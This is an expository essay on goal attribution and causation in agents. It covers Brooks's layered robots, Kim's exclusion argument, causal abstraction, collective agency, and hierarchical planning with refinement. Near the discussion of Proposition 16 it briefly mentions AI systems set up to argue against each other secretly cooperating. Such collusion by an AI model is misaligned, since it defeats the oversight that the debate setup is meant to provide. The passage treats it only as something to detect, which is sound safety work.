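- *Level 2* makes the robot explore, by finding a distant place that looks reachable and heading for it.

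A higher layer can read signals inside a lower one, block them or replace them with its own. The lower layer keeps running and contains no information about the layer above. If the higher layer does not send a signal in time, the robot falls back on simpler but still sensible behaviour. Poole and Mackworth's middle layer, by contrast, has no task until it receives a target.

In Brooks's first two layers, no module stores a destination, so there is none to pass down. The path-planning module in Level 2 does store a goal, as an angle to turn and a distance to travel, but it sends only directions to the layer below, which may change them to avoid obstacles. The module never receives a signal that the robot has arrived. It tracks the robot's actual movements and stops when they add up to roughly the right position.

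Brooks's layers also hide less from each other. Poole and Mackworth could rewrite their middle layer completely, as long as it still accepted a target and a time limit and reported whether the robot had arrived. In Brooks's design, a higher layer connects to particular wires inside the lower one, so changing those wires could break the higher layer. Brooks avoided this problem by never altering a layer once it worked.

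### Goals that an observer sees in the robot

People naturally describe Brooks's robot by its goals. With only level 0 running, it stays in an open space until something approaches and then moves away, and Brooks found that two people could herd it through doors. An observer might say that the robot wants to keep away from people, which predicts the herding. But a rolling chair would also make it move away, so a more accurate description is that it wants to keep away from anything that comes close. An observer can make that correction by watching the robot. Even the corrected description doesn't correspond to a stored goal, because the program only adds up forces and turns the wheels.

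With level 2 running, the robot often heads for the far end of the room. If people walk in front of it, it goes round them and continues. The description "It is trying to reach the far end" is as natural as the previous one, and here it matches a goal stored in the path-planning module.

Sometimes a sonar error makes the robot choose a place behind a wall. It drives up to the wall, where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancel out, so the avoidance module sends no direction and the robot stops. After a while, another module detects that the robot is idle and starts a search for somewhere else to go. An observer who thinks the robot has realised it can't get through and given up will correctly predict what it does next, even though no module has determined that the goal is unreachable.

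*A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, an MIT report, describes a robot that finds drink cans, picks them up and brings them home, using more than 40 independent behaviours running on 24 processors. The behaviours that find cans send no messages to those that move the arm. The robot stops driving when a can is in front of it, and the arm starts searching because the wheels have stopped turning. The hand closes when something interrupts a beam of light between its fingers, so if a person puts a can there, the robot takes it and pulls back its arm just as if it had found the can itself.

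"It is collecting cans" is a true and useful description of this robot. It lets us predict what the robot will do on many differently cluttered desks, which a list of its arm movements from one desk would not. On Dennett's view, the robot has the goal if the description predicts its behaviour this well, while List would let facts about the wiring count against the robot having the goal. Brooks warned that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that the complexity may be something an observer attributes to the creature.

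The description is wrong if it means that the robot reaches out because it has detected a can. If that were the reason, the arm should stay still when the desk is empty. Given how the robot works, though, the arm should start searching if someone stops the wheels in front of an empty desk, and the hand should close if someone puts a stapler between its fingers. These interventions can separate the two explanations, even though both fit everything the robot does on an ordinary day.

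## When a higher-level goal is a cause of behaviour

The textbook delivery robot turns towards the storage room because "storage room" is next on its list. But the list entry consists of electrical charges in a memory chip, and those charges, together with the rest of the circuitry, are enough to turn the wheels. The goal itself may then seem to cause nothing. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument, which is about human minds.

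### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. The example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, which divides the argument into claims that each look plausible. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Jennie's want depends on her brain. It couldn't have been different unless something physical had been different too, a relation that philosophers call supervenience. But the want is not identical to her brain state, because a different brain state could have amounted to the same want.
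2. Her brain state is enough, by itself, to make her arm move.
3. Nothing has two sufficient causes at the same time, unless independent causes happen to coincide, as when lightning strikes a house just as a lit match falls into the rubbish.
4. The want is not independent of the brain state, so this is no coincidence. The brain state causes the movement, and the want does nothing.

Step 2 rests on the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), defenders of this principle appeal to conservation laws and to the history of physics, in which physicists have never needed a mental cause to fill a gap in an explanation. The principle is especially hard to doubt when applied to a robot, because engineers can trace the robot's signals.

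Kim argued against the popular view that wants are distinct from brain states, depend on them and still cause movements. He did not conclude that people's wants have no effects. Wants can still cause movements if wanting a peach, in humans, simply is a certain kind of brain state. But then a hungry person and a hungry shark are in two similar states and do not share the single state of hunger. Likewise, two robots that store their destinations differently could not share the goal of reaching the café.

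The argument also applies beyond minds, to any property that different physical states can realise, including most properties in biology and geology. In the parcel example, the trip described by routes depends on the trip described by roads, which depends on the steering commands, which depend on voltages. If Kim is right, only the lowest of these levels causes anything. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is flawed, since nobody doubts that earthquakes knock down buildings. Others reply that we still need to explain how a higher-level property can cause anything when the physical details are already enough to produce the effect.

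### Causes with the right amount of detail

Stephen Yablo's 1992 answer uses the example of a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red things. In the version given in *Proportionality* (2021), Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, so by Kim's reasoning the redness did nothing. Yablo held that the redness caused the peck. "Scarlet" is too specific, because it suggests that she would have ignored a crimson target. He called a cause proportional to its effect when it has the right amount of detail.

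In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies turned this idea into the test that List uses for mental states. In all relevantly similar situations, the effect must occur whenever the cause is present (the presence condition) and must not occur when the cause is absent (the absence condition).

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the presence condition, because 100 mg would not have worked. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, because 200 mg would have worked too. "A dose of at least 150 mg" meets both conditions, so it made the difference.

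List and Menzies apply the test to experiments by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, who recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% by guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same averages. If the sequence had been slightly different, the monkey would still have had the same intention and made the same reach. So the intention, rather than the exact sequence, made the difference. The recordings support this only in part, because they show a correlation and the program was wrong about a third of the time. List and Menzies treat the link between intention and reach as exact to keep the argument simple.

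The test doesn't always favour the higher level. If Sophie has learned to peck only at crimson, and the trainer has cards in many shades of red, then the crimson makes the difference and the redness doesn't, because she would have ignored a scarlet card. But if the only red card in the laboratory is crimson, both properties pass the test, because any red target she might easily have seen would have been crimson and made her peck. Kim presented his principle as something we can know just by thinking about causation. But on the difference-making account, it depends on the particular system whether a goal excludes its physical details as causes, the details exclude the goal, or both are causes.

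A goal has the strongest claim to be a cause of behaviour when the behaviour would still have occurred if the goal had been physically realised in a slightly different way. List and Menzies call such an effect realisation-insensitive. In these cases the goal is a cause of the behaviour and its exact physical realisation is not, which is the opposite of Kim's conclusion.

According to a related reply, the goal and the physical state explain different things. When someone hails a taxi, their brain state explains the exact path of their arm, while their belief that a taxi is coming explains why the movement was a hailing. Similarly, in the earlier phone example, John's tension explains the loudness of his "hello" but not why he said that word. Kim's defenders can answer that the exact path of the arm, in that street, already makes the movement a hailing. The brain state therefore also causes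 the hailing, and the worry about double causation returns.

### What Kim's side can answer

Kim took causation to be production, in which one thing brings another about. This is a stronger notion than making a difference, and he cited Elizabeth Anscombe for it. List and Menzies object that neither Kim nor Anscombe explained what production is. If it means only that the cause is reliably enough for the effect, it is too weak. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is enough to guarantee that he won't get pregnant, but the pill isn't the reason he doesn't get pregnant.

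That example shows that production has to be more than sufficiency, but not that production doesn't exist. A defender of Kim could say that a cause passes energy to its effect, and that the charges in the memory chip do this while the goal passes on no energy of its own. Even so, anyone who wants to redirect the robot, or to know what it would have done with another destination, needs to know what makes a difference to its behaviour.

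Kim also claimed that his argument relied on a perfectly intuitive understanding of causation. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* reports three experiments that tested whether people without philosophical training share this understanding. Participants were willing to count both a higher-level property and its physical realiser as causes of the same effect, and they saw no problem with this double causation. These results undermine Kim's appeal to intuition, though ordinary people could be wrong about causation.

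Other critics accept the idea of making a difference but doubt the details. Yablo thought a mental state is related to a brain state as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that shades of one colour exclude each other, while the physical states that realise one mental state need not. List and Menzies avoid this problem because they don't rely on the comparison, but their phrase "relevantly similar" is a weak point. On David Lewis's standard theory, the actual situation is more similar to itself than any other situation is, so the presence condition holds automatically whenever the cause and the effect both occur. The redness of a crimson card would then count as making a difference even to a pigeon that pecks only at crimson. List and Menzies avoid this by letting several situations tie for most similar. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) replies that they don't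 explain how many situations should tie, which leaves a free parameter in the theory.

According to James Woodward's interventionist theory, X causes Y, roughly, if changing X from outside would change Y while the other causes of Y stay fixed. Baumgartner argued in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that this theory excludes higher-level causes too, and on weaker premises than Kim's. To test whether Jennie's want moves her arm, we would have to change the want while keeping her brain state fixed, which is impossible if the want depends on the brain state.

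*Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) answers that such arguments control for the wrong things. In Simon's building, a room's average temperature can't rise while every cubicle stays at its old temperature, but we don't conclude from this that average temperature has no effects. This answer seems right, but it leaves a practical difficulty. Changing a goal also changes something physical, and the behaviour may be responding to a physical detail unrelated to the goal. An experimenter can check for this by setting the same goal in several physical ways and seeing whether the behaviour is the same each time.

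### Causal abstraction

Computer scientists and statisticians have made this check precise. Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models in which interventions on the simpler model match interventions on the detailed one. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave an influential definition in 2017, which they called an exact transformation. Let X stand for the variables of the detailed model and Z for those of the simpler one. The definition needs two maps:

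- τ translates each setting of X into a setting of Z.
- ω translates each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simpler one.

The simpler model passes if, for every allowed intervention i,

P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Z | do(ω(i))).

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the simpler model. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) explains that both orders must give the same result. Doing nothing usually counts as an intervention too, so the simpler model must also match the detailed model's behaviour when we don't intervene.

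Causal abstraction goes further than encapsulation because it also covers what would happen if someone reset a variable that the agent normally sets itself.

### One goal stored in two ways

Suppose an operator can enter the delivery robot's destination as a name or as map coordinates. The café is to the left of the next junction and the depot is to the right. The detailed model has an entry, which has four possible values, and a turn. The simpler model has a goal, which is either the café or the depot, and a turn. The map τ drops the format of the entry, and ω maps setting either café entry to setting the goal to the café.

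| Entry set from outside | Goal | Turn with correct coordinates | Turn with outdated café coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the café | Café | Left | Left |
| Coordinates of the café | Café | Left | Right |
| Name of the depot | Depot | Right | Right |
| Coordinates of the depot | Depot | Right | Right |

With correct coordinates, the simpler model, whose rule is "left for the café, right for the depot", passes. If we set the entry to the café's coordinates, the robot turns left, which translates as "goal café, turn left". If we instead translate first and set the goal to the café, the rule also gives a left turn. The other three entries match too, so "it turned left because it was going to the café" correctly states a cause of the turn.

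Now suppose the café has moved from the right of the junction to the left, and nobody has updated its coordinates. Setting the name makes the robot turn left, and setting the coordinates makes it turn right. Both interventions translate into "set the goal to the café", so the simpler model has to predict the same turn for both and, whatever its rule, will be wrong about at least one.

Ordinary records might not reveal the problem. If operators enter the name nine times in ten, the robot turns left on 90% of its café trips, and the rule "left with probability 0.9" fits the records. But the probability is actually 1 when someone sets the name and 0 when someone sets the coordinates. As with the district and its roadworks, we could fix the model by splitting the goal in two, or keep the model and fix the robot by updating the coordinates.

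Researchers often accept an approximate match and measure its average error over many interventions. The rule "café means left" is wrong for half of the café interventions if the two kinds of entry have equal weight, and for a tenth if each kind is weighted by how often operators use it. The average error can therefore be low even when the explanation always fails for one kind of intervention. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* lets modellers give more weight to the interventions that interest them.

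### Which interventions count

Some false models also satisfy the definition of an exact transformation. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern showed this with pairs of simple models in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), and the earlier detour example can show it too. In the true model, the road is closed one day in ten, and the closure makes the robot take the detour. In a backward model, the robot takes the detour one day in ten for no reason, and this closes the road. Suppose the only intervention allowed in the backward model sets both variables at once. We can then translate "close the road" as "close the road and put the robot on the detour". Both models now predict a closed road and a detour, and their predictions also match for days without an intervention. The backward model therefore satisfies the definition, even though it reverses cause and effect.

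Beckers and Halpern fix this by letting τ determine ω, so nobody can choose the translation of interventions to suit the model. Here τ leaves every value as it is, so "close the road" can only mean closing the road. In the backward model, closing the road leaves the chance of a detour at one in ten, so the model fails. Beckers and Halpern also define a strong version, in which the simpler model has to be right about every intervention that sets its variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains that these interventions matter most because anyone who could carry out all of them could identify the whole causal model.

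Atticus Geiger and colleagues extended the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) for use on trained neural networks, whose internal values researchers can overwrite. They showed that if the model by roads is an exact transformation of the model by steering commands, and the model by routes is an exact transformation of the model by roads, then the model by routes is an exact transformation of the model by steering commands. One can therefore test a nested explanation by checking each pair of adjacent levels.

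The definitions support the narrow claim that if a model passes the test, setting the goal in any of the ways the test covers changes the behaviour as the model predicts. This claim is compatible with Kim's argument and doesn't refute it, because the definitions don't mention production.

### Agents made of agents

The delivery robot's goal is stored in one machine, but the parts of a company have goals of their own. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has called for a mathematical theory of "hierarchical agency", meaning agents composed of other agents. He wants the theory to use the same type of object at every level, rather than, for example, treating employees as agents and the company as a contract between them. He also wants it to let the levels have different beliefs, and to let one level have goals about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Newell's knowledge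 level can't do any of this because it doesn't allow an agent to consist of smaller agents.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use causal abstraction to build part of such a theory. Like Dennett, they judge agency by prediction, so a group is a collective agent if treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does.

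These models use two kinds of variable. An object variable records what happens, such as which road a robot takes. A mechanism variable records the rule that determines it, such as the robot's policy. Mechanisms can respond to each other, so a robot that learns may adopt a new policy when the rewards change. An agent is a mechanism that responds rationally, in every context, to some utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. In most of the examples, responding rationally means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility, given the other mechanisms.

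By that definition anything is an agent, because every policy is a best response for something that values all outcomes equally. This is the problem of Dennett's lectern again. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts when given the same inputs. A lectern does the same thing in every context, so it is only a trivial agent.

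A *mechanised abstraction* is a high-level model that passes the test of intervening and translating for changes to mechanisms. Each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap. If P(V | do(m)) gives the probabilities of what happens after someone sets the mechanisms to m, the requirement is again

P(τ(V) | do(m)) = P(V* | do(ω(m))),

where V* stands for the high-level object variables. Agents that respond to each other can settle into more than one stable pattern, and the two models have to agree on the whole set of patterns. The abstraction is *strong* if some low-level change can bring about every possible setting of the high-level mechanisms.

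The theory meets Kulveit's main demand because it uses the same definition of an agent at both levels. It does less to meet his other demands. For example, the high-level model leaves out the employees, so it has no obvious way to represent a company's wish for their loyalty.

### The actor and the critic

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high score from the critic, and the critic tries to make its scores match the rewards. Neither part is trying to get a high reward, but the system as a whole seems to be. A standard graphical test for incentives suggests that neither part has any reason to influence the state of the world, although the reward depends on that state. Earlier researchers had suggested treating the two parts as one agent, but had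 not shown why that was correct.

In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse, there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two states, also 0 and 1. Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances that each action leads to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward in each state. The critic gives action 0 the score

q₀ = (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁,

and gives action 1 the score q₁, with s₁ in place of s₀. The actor then takes the action with the higher score.

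Suppose action 0 is the main road, action 1 is a detour, and state 1 is an early delivery. The main road leads to an early delivery with probability 0.3 and the detour with probability 0.8. The chance of a reward is 0.9 for an early delivery and 0.1 for a late one. The critic scores the main road at 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 and the detour at 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so the actor takes the detour. If someone reverses the rewards, so that late deliveries usually earn them, the scores become 0.66 and 0.26, and the actor takes the main road.

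A single agent that maximises expected reward can replace the actor and critic. Its expected rewards equal the critic's scores, so it makes the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the s and r values, and that the single agent is a strong mechanised abstraction of the pair. It is therefore correct to say that the system took the detour to get the reward, although neither the actor nor the critic has that goal.

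The result depends on the critic being right about both actions. The critic is penalised only for misjudging the action that the actor takes. Suppose it correctly scores the main road at 0.34 and wrongly scores the detour at 0. The actor will keep to the main road, so the critic will never be penalised for its mistake. Each part is then doing as well as it can by its own standard, but the system misses the higher reward. The model excludes this case by assuming that the critic's scores are accurate. The single-agent model also has no variable for the critic, so it can't be used to predict the effect of tampering with the scores. It describes a system that has finished learning and learned well, so it is less reliable during training.

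### When the parts do not form an agent

Two agents with the same goal cannot always be modelled as a single agent. Suppose two robots have to carry a sofa through one of two doors. Each gets 1 if both use the left door, 2 if both use the right door, and 0 if they choose different doors. If each chooses the best door given the other's choice, they could settle on the right door or get stuck on the left, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both robots would always choose the right door. It is therefore not a valid abstraction of the pair, because it leaves out the stable outcome in which both use the left door.

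Jørgensen and colleagues found that the problem disappears under a different kind of rationality, in which each robot chooses as though the other will adapt to its choice. Both robots then pick the right door, and the pair counts as one agent. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on how its members reason as well as on their goals.

They also prove a result, Proposition 16, that rules out agency at the higher level. Suppose the high-level model is a strong mechanised abstraction, and consider one high-level variable, such as the behaviour of a fleet of robots. The fleet is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

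- *Fixed parts:* none of the low-level mechanisms that make up the fleet responds to changes in other mechanisms.
- *Unmerged inputs:* the high-level model keeps apart all the different inputs that the fleet can receive.

The proof compares any two high-level contexts. Because the abstraction is strong, each context results from some low-level change. The robots' rules are the same in both contexts, so each input gives the same probabilities of low-level behaviour. Since the high-level model merges no inputs, the fleet's response to each input is the same in both contexts. The fleet therefore never adapts, so it is not a non-trivial agent.

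The condition on inputs exists because merging inputs can make fixed rules look adaptive. Suppose every robot turns left from the main road and right from the side road, but the high-level model records only that a robot is in the district. If the share of robots on the main road falls from 90% to 50%, the share of left turns falls too, and the fleet seems to have changed its policy even though every robot still follows the same rule.

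This definition of agency is demanding. Brooks's robot steers round obstacles, but its program stays the same whatever happens. It therefore isn't a non-trivial agent unless the model also includes the engineer who would have rewritten the program for a different purpose. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help show that AI systems set up to argue against each other are not secretly cooperating. But the proposition doesn't cover systems that adapt to each other, which are more worrying.

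### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

U = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, though less and less as it grows, and lose from the total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences by lowering a, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out how much each country would then pollute.

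The high-level model has no citizens. Each country is an agent with a utility function of the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. If every country makes its best response to the others, it pollutes

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in each country's A/B, so it served as the map ω. The researchers then tested the model on 500 new changes, under three voting systems:

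- In *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting*, payments make it worthwhile for citizens to report their true preferences, and the country chooses the level that maximises their total utility.
- In *median voting*, the country chooses the middle vote.
- Under a *random dictator*, one citizen picked by chance decides for the country.

The baseline always predicts the pollution that would occur if nobody's preferences had changed. The errors are averages, added up over the five countries.

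| Voting system | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The result for VCG was certain to be good, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form of the country's utility function. The high-level model is therefore correct by construction, and the small error comes from fitting it. The result for median voting is more informative, because the middle voter's choices followed, to a good approximation, from one stable set of national preferences even though nothing guaranteed that they would.

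The model failed for the random dictator even though the researchers gave it an average of the citizens' own values for D/B. This failure doesn't show that such a country has no goals, because after each draw the country does exactly what its dictator wants, and the dictator's utility function has the form that the model assumes. But the country has no goal that stays the same from one draw to the next. The test also required a single prediction of an outcome that depends on chance, while the definition of a mechanised abstraction compares probabilities. A model that drew each country's preferences at random could do much better.

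The low errors for the other two systems show that treating countries as agents is accurate enough in this simulation, but not that it is necessary. The baseline ignores the changes in preferences. A network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without giving countries any goals, might have done just as well. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that a model with national goals would help answer questions such as how one country would react to another's new policy, but they don't compare it with a model without goals on such questions.

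## Hierarchical plans and when they can be carried out

A causal abstraction gives a simpler model of a mechanism that already exists. Planning programs often start with the simple model instead. They choose a course of action in it and then look for a refinement, a lower-level course of action that carries it out. The plan "take route A, then route C, then deliver" is useful to the delivery robot only if some set of roads fits it, so planning researchers have studied when a high-level plan is sure to have a refinement.

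### Planning first and adding details later

An early planning program called STRIPS described each action by its effects and its preconditions, which have to hold before the action. Sacerdoti (1974), in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, modified STRIPS to make ABSTRIPS, which plans at several levels. At the top level, ABSTRIPS ignores most preconditions, so it finds a short plan quickly. At each lower level, it restores some of the preconditions and adds any steps needed to meet them, until it has restored them all.

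Helmert (2006), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, shows why this is attractive with a parcel that has to go from one city to another. Cars drive within each city, and a truck drives between them. If we ignore where the vehicles are, the plan has six steps:

1. Load the parcel into a car.
2. Unload it where the first city meets the highway.
3. Load it into the truck.
4. Unload it where the highway meets the second city.
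5. Load it into a car there.
6. Unload it at its destination.

If we restore the rule that a vehicle must be in the right place for loading and unloading, each of the six steps requires one trip by one vehicle. These trips don't disrupt the steps, because the parcel needs a vehicle to move but a vehicle can drive with or without a parcel.

Circular dependencies undermine this. If a car couldn't move until a parcel containing its new battery arrived, getting the car to one parcel would mean delivering another first, which could be as hard as the original problem. Helmert also warns that ignoring the wrong preconditions can make preparing for the first step of the abstract plan harder than achieving the goal itself.

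### Tasks, methods and the reasons for a step

ABSTRIPS works out its own intermediate steps. In a hierarchical task network, a human author supplies knowledge about how to break a job down:

- A *task* is something to get done, such as delivering a parcel.
- A *method* is one way of splitting a task into smaller tasks, with the conditions under which it applies.
- A *primitive action* is a task that needs no further splitting.

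The planner starts with one large task, picks a method that applies and replaces the task with the smaller ones. It continues until only primitive actions remain, and if it gets stuck it goes back and tries another method. Its choices form a tree. For the robot's trip to the café, the tree might look like this:

- Get the parcel to its customer
  - Travel to the café
    - Take route A: road a, road b
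    - Take route C: road f, road g
  - Deliver: unload, get a signature

The robot took road f because it was taking route C, which is one line up in the plan. The lines above that show that it was taking route C to travel to the café, and travelling there to get the parcel to its customer. Going up the tree answers Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions, and going down it answers "How?". The planner stored these reasons while it was making the plan, so nobody has to ask the robot for them or guess.

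Some "why" questions can't be answered from the tree alone. The robot unloads before it gets the signature because nobody may sign for a parcel that is still on board. This reason is a precondition of the next action, not a task higher up in the tree. Answering "Why route C and not route B?" requires the conditions on the methods the planner rejected. The reason a delivery includes a signature may be a company rule that the method's author had in mind but never wrote down.

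A task is also not automatically a subgoal, because a method can list tasks without stating what they should achieve. To treat "deliver" as a subgoal, we have to specify what condition it should bring about.

### Two theories and a mapping between them

The café example comes from a framework by Banihashemi and colleagues that makes these conditions explicit. The framework has a high-level theory, D_h, and a low-level theory, D_l. Each is a set of logical statements about the starting situation, when each action is possible and what it changes. A refinement mapping, m, translates each high-level fact into a low-level condition and each high-level action into a program of low-level actions, which may leave some choices open.

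| High level | Low level, according to m |
|---|---|
| Take route A to junction 2 | Take a road to junction 1, then a road to junction 2 |
| Take route C to the café | Take a road to junction 4, then a road to the café |
| Deliver | Unload, then get a signature |
| The parcel has priority | The weather is bad or the parcel is express |
| The parcel is delivered | The parcel is unloaded and signed for |

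The high-level plan has three actions: route A, route C and deliver. Its refinement has six: four choices of road, unloading and getting a signature. The high-level plan ends with the parcel delivered, and the refinement ends with it unloaded and signed for, which is the translation of "delivered" under m.

To define when such a pair of theories fits together, we need the idea of a model from logic. A model of a theory is one complete way things could be that agrees with everything in the theory. If a theory leaves open whether the parcel has priority, the parcel has priority in some of its models and not in others. We write M_h ~ₘ M_l when a high-level model M_h and a low-level model M_l match. Two models match if they agree on all the high-level facts at the start, a high-level action is possible in M_h exactly when some refinement of it is possible in M_l, and the models still match after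 the action.

- D_h is a *sound* abstraction of D_l if, for every model M_l of D_l, there is a model M_h of D_h with M_h ~ₘ M_l.
- D_h is a *complete* abstraction of D_l if, for every model M_h of D_h, there is a model M_l of D_l with M_h ~ₘ M_l.

Soundness means that if D_h implies that a plan will reach a goal, D_l implies that some refinement of the plan will reach the translated goal. Completeness means that D_h settles every high-level question that D_l settles, so if D_l implies that some refinement of a plan will reach the translated goal, D_h implies that the plan will reach the original goal.

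In the café example, D_l includes the fact that the parcel is express and so has priority, but D_h doesn't specify whether it has priority. D_h therefore leaves open the possibility that the robot could take route A and then route B, which D_l rules out. The abstraction is sound but not complete. This causes no errors as long as we rely only on what D_h guarantees, which includes route C but not route B. Banihashemi and colleagues make the abstraction complete by adding to D_h the fact that the parcel has priority and a full list of which places each route connects.

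They also prove that an abstraction is sound exactly when D_l implies three things: the translated starting facts are true, the translated preconditions of each high-level action hold exactly when it has a workable refinement, and its translated effects are right. The last two must remain true after any series of high-level actions. If roadworks closed every road from junction 2 to junction 4, D_h would still permit route C, so the preconditions would be wrong and the abstraction would no longer be sound.

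### Refining one step at a time

Soundness implies that all refinements of a high-level action lead to the same high-level facts, and that if the next action is possible after one refinement, it is possible after all of them. This strict form of encapsulation saves a great deal of work because the planner never has to go back and change an earlier choice. For example, it can choose roads for route A and keep them when it chooses roads for route C.

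Suppose a plan has 6 steps and each has 10 candidate refinements. If the choice at one step can't ruin a later one, the planner can work through the steps separately, which takes at most 60 checks. Otherwise, it might have to try all one million (10⁶) combinations. A burglar saves time in the same way when each dial on a safe clicks at its correct setting, because he can solve the dials one at a time.

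Leaving out something that matters can easily break soundness. Suppose the robot has a small battery, and one of the roads to junction 2 is so steep that the robot can't go further after taking it. The choice of road for route A then affects whether route C is possible. As with the district and its roadworks, the designer can either add the battery to the high-level facts or remove the steep road from the refinements of route A.

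Banihashemi and colleagues can guarantee a definite list of actions only when D_l settles every fact. Suppose two roads lead to junction 1, and D_l implies that exactly one of them is closed but not which. Route A has a refinement whichever road is closed, so soundness still holds, but no single list of roads works in both cases.

### Reading a log in high-level terms

A mapping also helps someone who has only a log of the low-level actions and wants to know what the robot did. Often several high-level descriptions fit. If the robot could carry out both "deliver" and "return to sender" just by unloading, then a log containing only "unload" would fit either. Banihashemi and colleagues give three conditions that prevent this:

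- A finished refinement of one high-level action is never a refinement of a different one, or the beginning of one.
- No one can extend a finished refinement of an action into a longer refinement of the same action.
- Every refinement contains at least one low-level action.

Without the second condition, we couldn't tell whether the robot had finished an action or was still doing it. Without the third, any number of high-level actions might have happened without leaving a trace in the log. When all three hold, any log that a series of high-level actions could have produced fits only one series. If the log contains road a and road b, the robot must have taken route A, so the parcel is at junction 2 and "deliver" can't come next.

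A further condition requires every possible log to consist of finished high-level actions, followed at most by the beginning of another, so that the log can always be read in high-level terms. If the robot could turn back at junction 4, its log would contain a trip that belongs to no route, and the high-level reading would stop at "took route A", whatever the robot did afterwards.

These conditions justify a modest explanation. "It took route A" is the only correct description in the vocabulary the designer chose, but a different mapping could produce another description of the same log. The first condition also assumes that no action serves two goals. The description does not identify a goal, because a robot on patrol could have taken route A too.

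### Abstract plans with no refinement

ABSTRIPS doesn't guarantee soundness, because some abstract plans have no refinement. Every real solution does have an abstract counterpart, since ignoring preconditions only makes more plans look possible. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes the missing guarantee, which is that whenever a problem has a detailed solution, every abstract solution has a refinement. A planner using a hierarchy with this property never needs to go back and change the abstract plan. Helmert reports that researchers can rarely guarantee the property in actual planning problems.

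Small risks add up over the steps of a plan, as small errors do over chained predictions. If each step has a refinement with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then a six-step plan can be carried out with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and a twenty-step plan with probability of about 0.12.

How much this matters depends on how much search abstraction saves. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, calculate the saving for a planner that has b possible actions at each point and needs k actions to fill each gap. If b is 3, k is 4 and the full solution has 16 actions, a direct search considers up to 3¹⁶ sequences, or about 43 million. With one abstract level, the planner first finds a four-step plan among 3⁴ = 81 sequences, then fills each of the four gaps by searching another 81, for a total of 405.

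That figure assumes the planner can fill each gap independently. If two gaps interact, the planner has to solve them together, which means considering 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences instead of 162. If all four interact, the number returns to 43 million. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under ideal assumptions, hierarchical search grows linearly with the length of the solution, while direct search grows exponentially.

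*The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) drops the assumption that every abstract plan has a refinement. In its model, abstraction speeds up the search considerably if the probability of a refinement is very high or very low, but not necessarily if it is in between. A likely reason is that when most plans have no refinement, the bad ones fail early, whereas in the middle range the planner can work through several levels of detail before a plan fails. In the paper's experiments with ABSTRIPS and a related planner, however, abstraction helped only where most abstract plans had refinements, and elsewhere it sometimes made the planner slower.

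### The Sussman anomaly

Interacting subgoals can make a planner fail even in a problem with three blocks. In a puzzle named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move one block at a time, and the block it moves must have nothing on top.

The goal has two obvious subgoals, so a planner might achieve one and then the other:

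- *A on B first.* The robot moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C it has to take A off again, which undoes the first subgoal.
- *B on C first.* The robot puts B on C straight away. But A is now at the bottom of the pile, so to move A it has to take B off C, which again undoes the first subgoal.

The shortest solution has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first and last moves serve the subgoal of getting A onto B, and the middle one serves the other subgoal. We can still explain each move by naming the subgoal it serves, but we can't describe the robot as finishing one subgoal and then starting the next.

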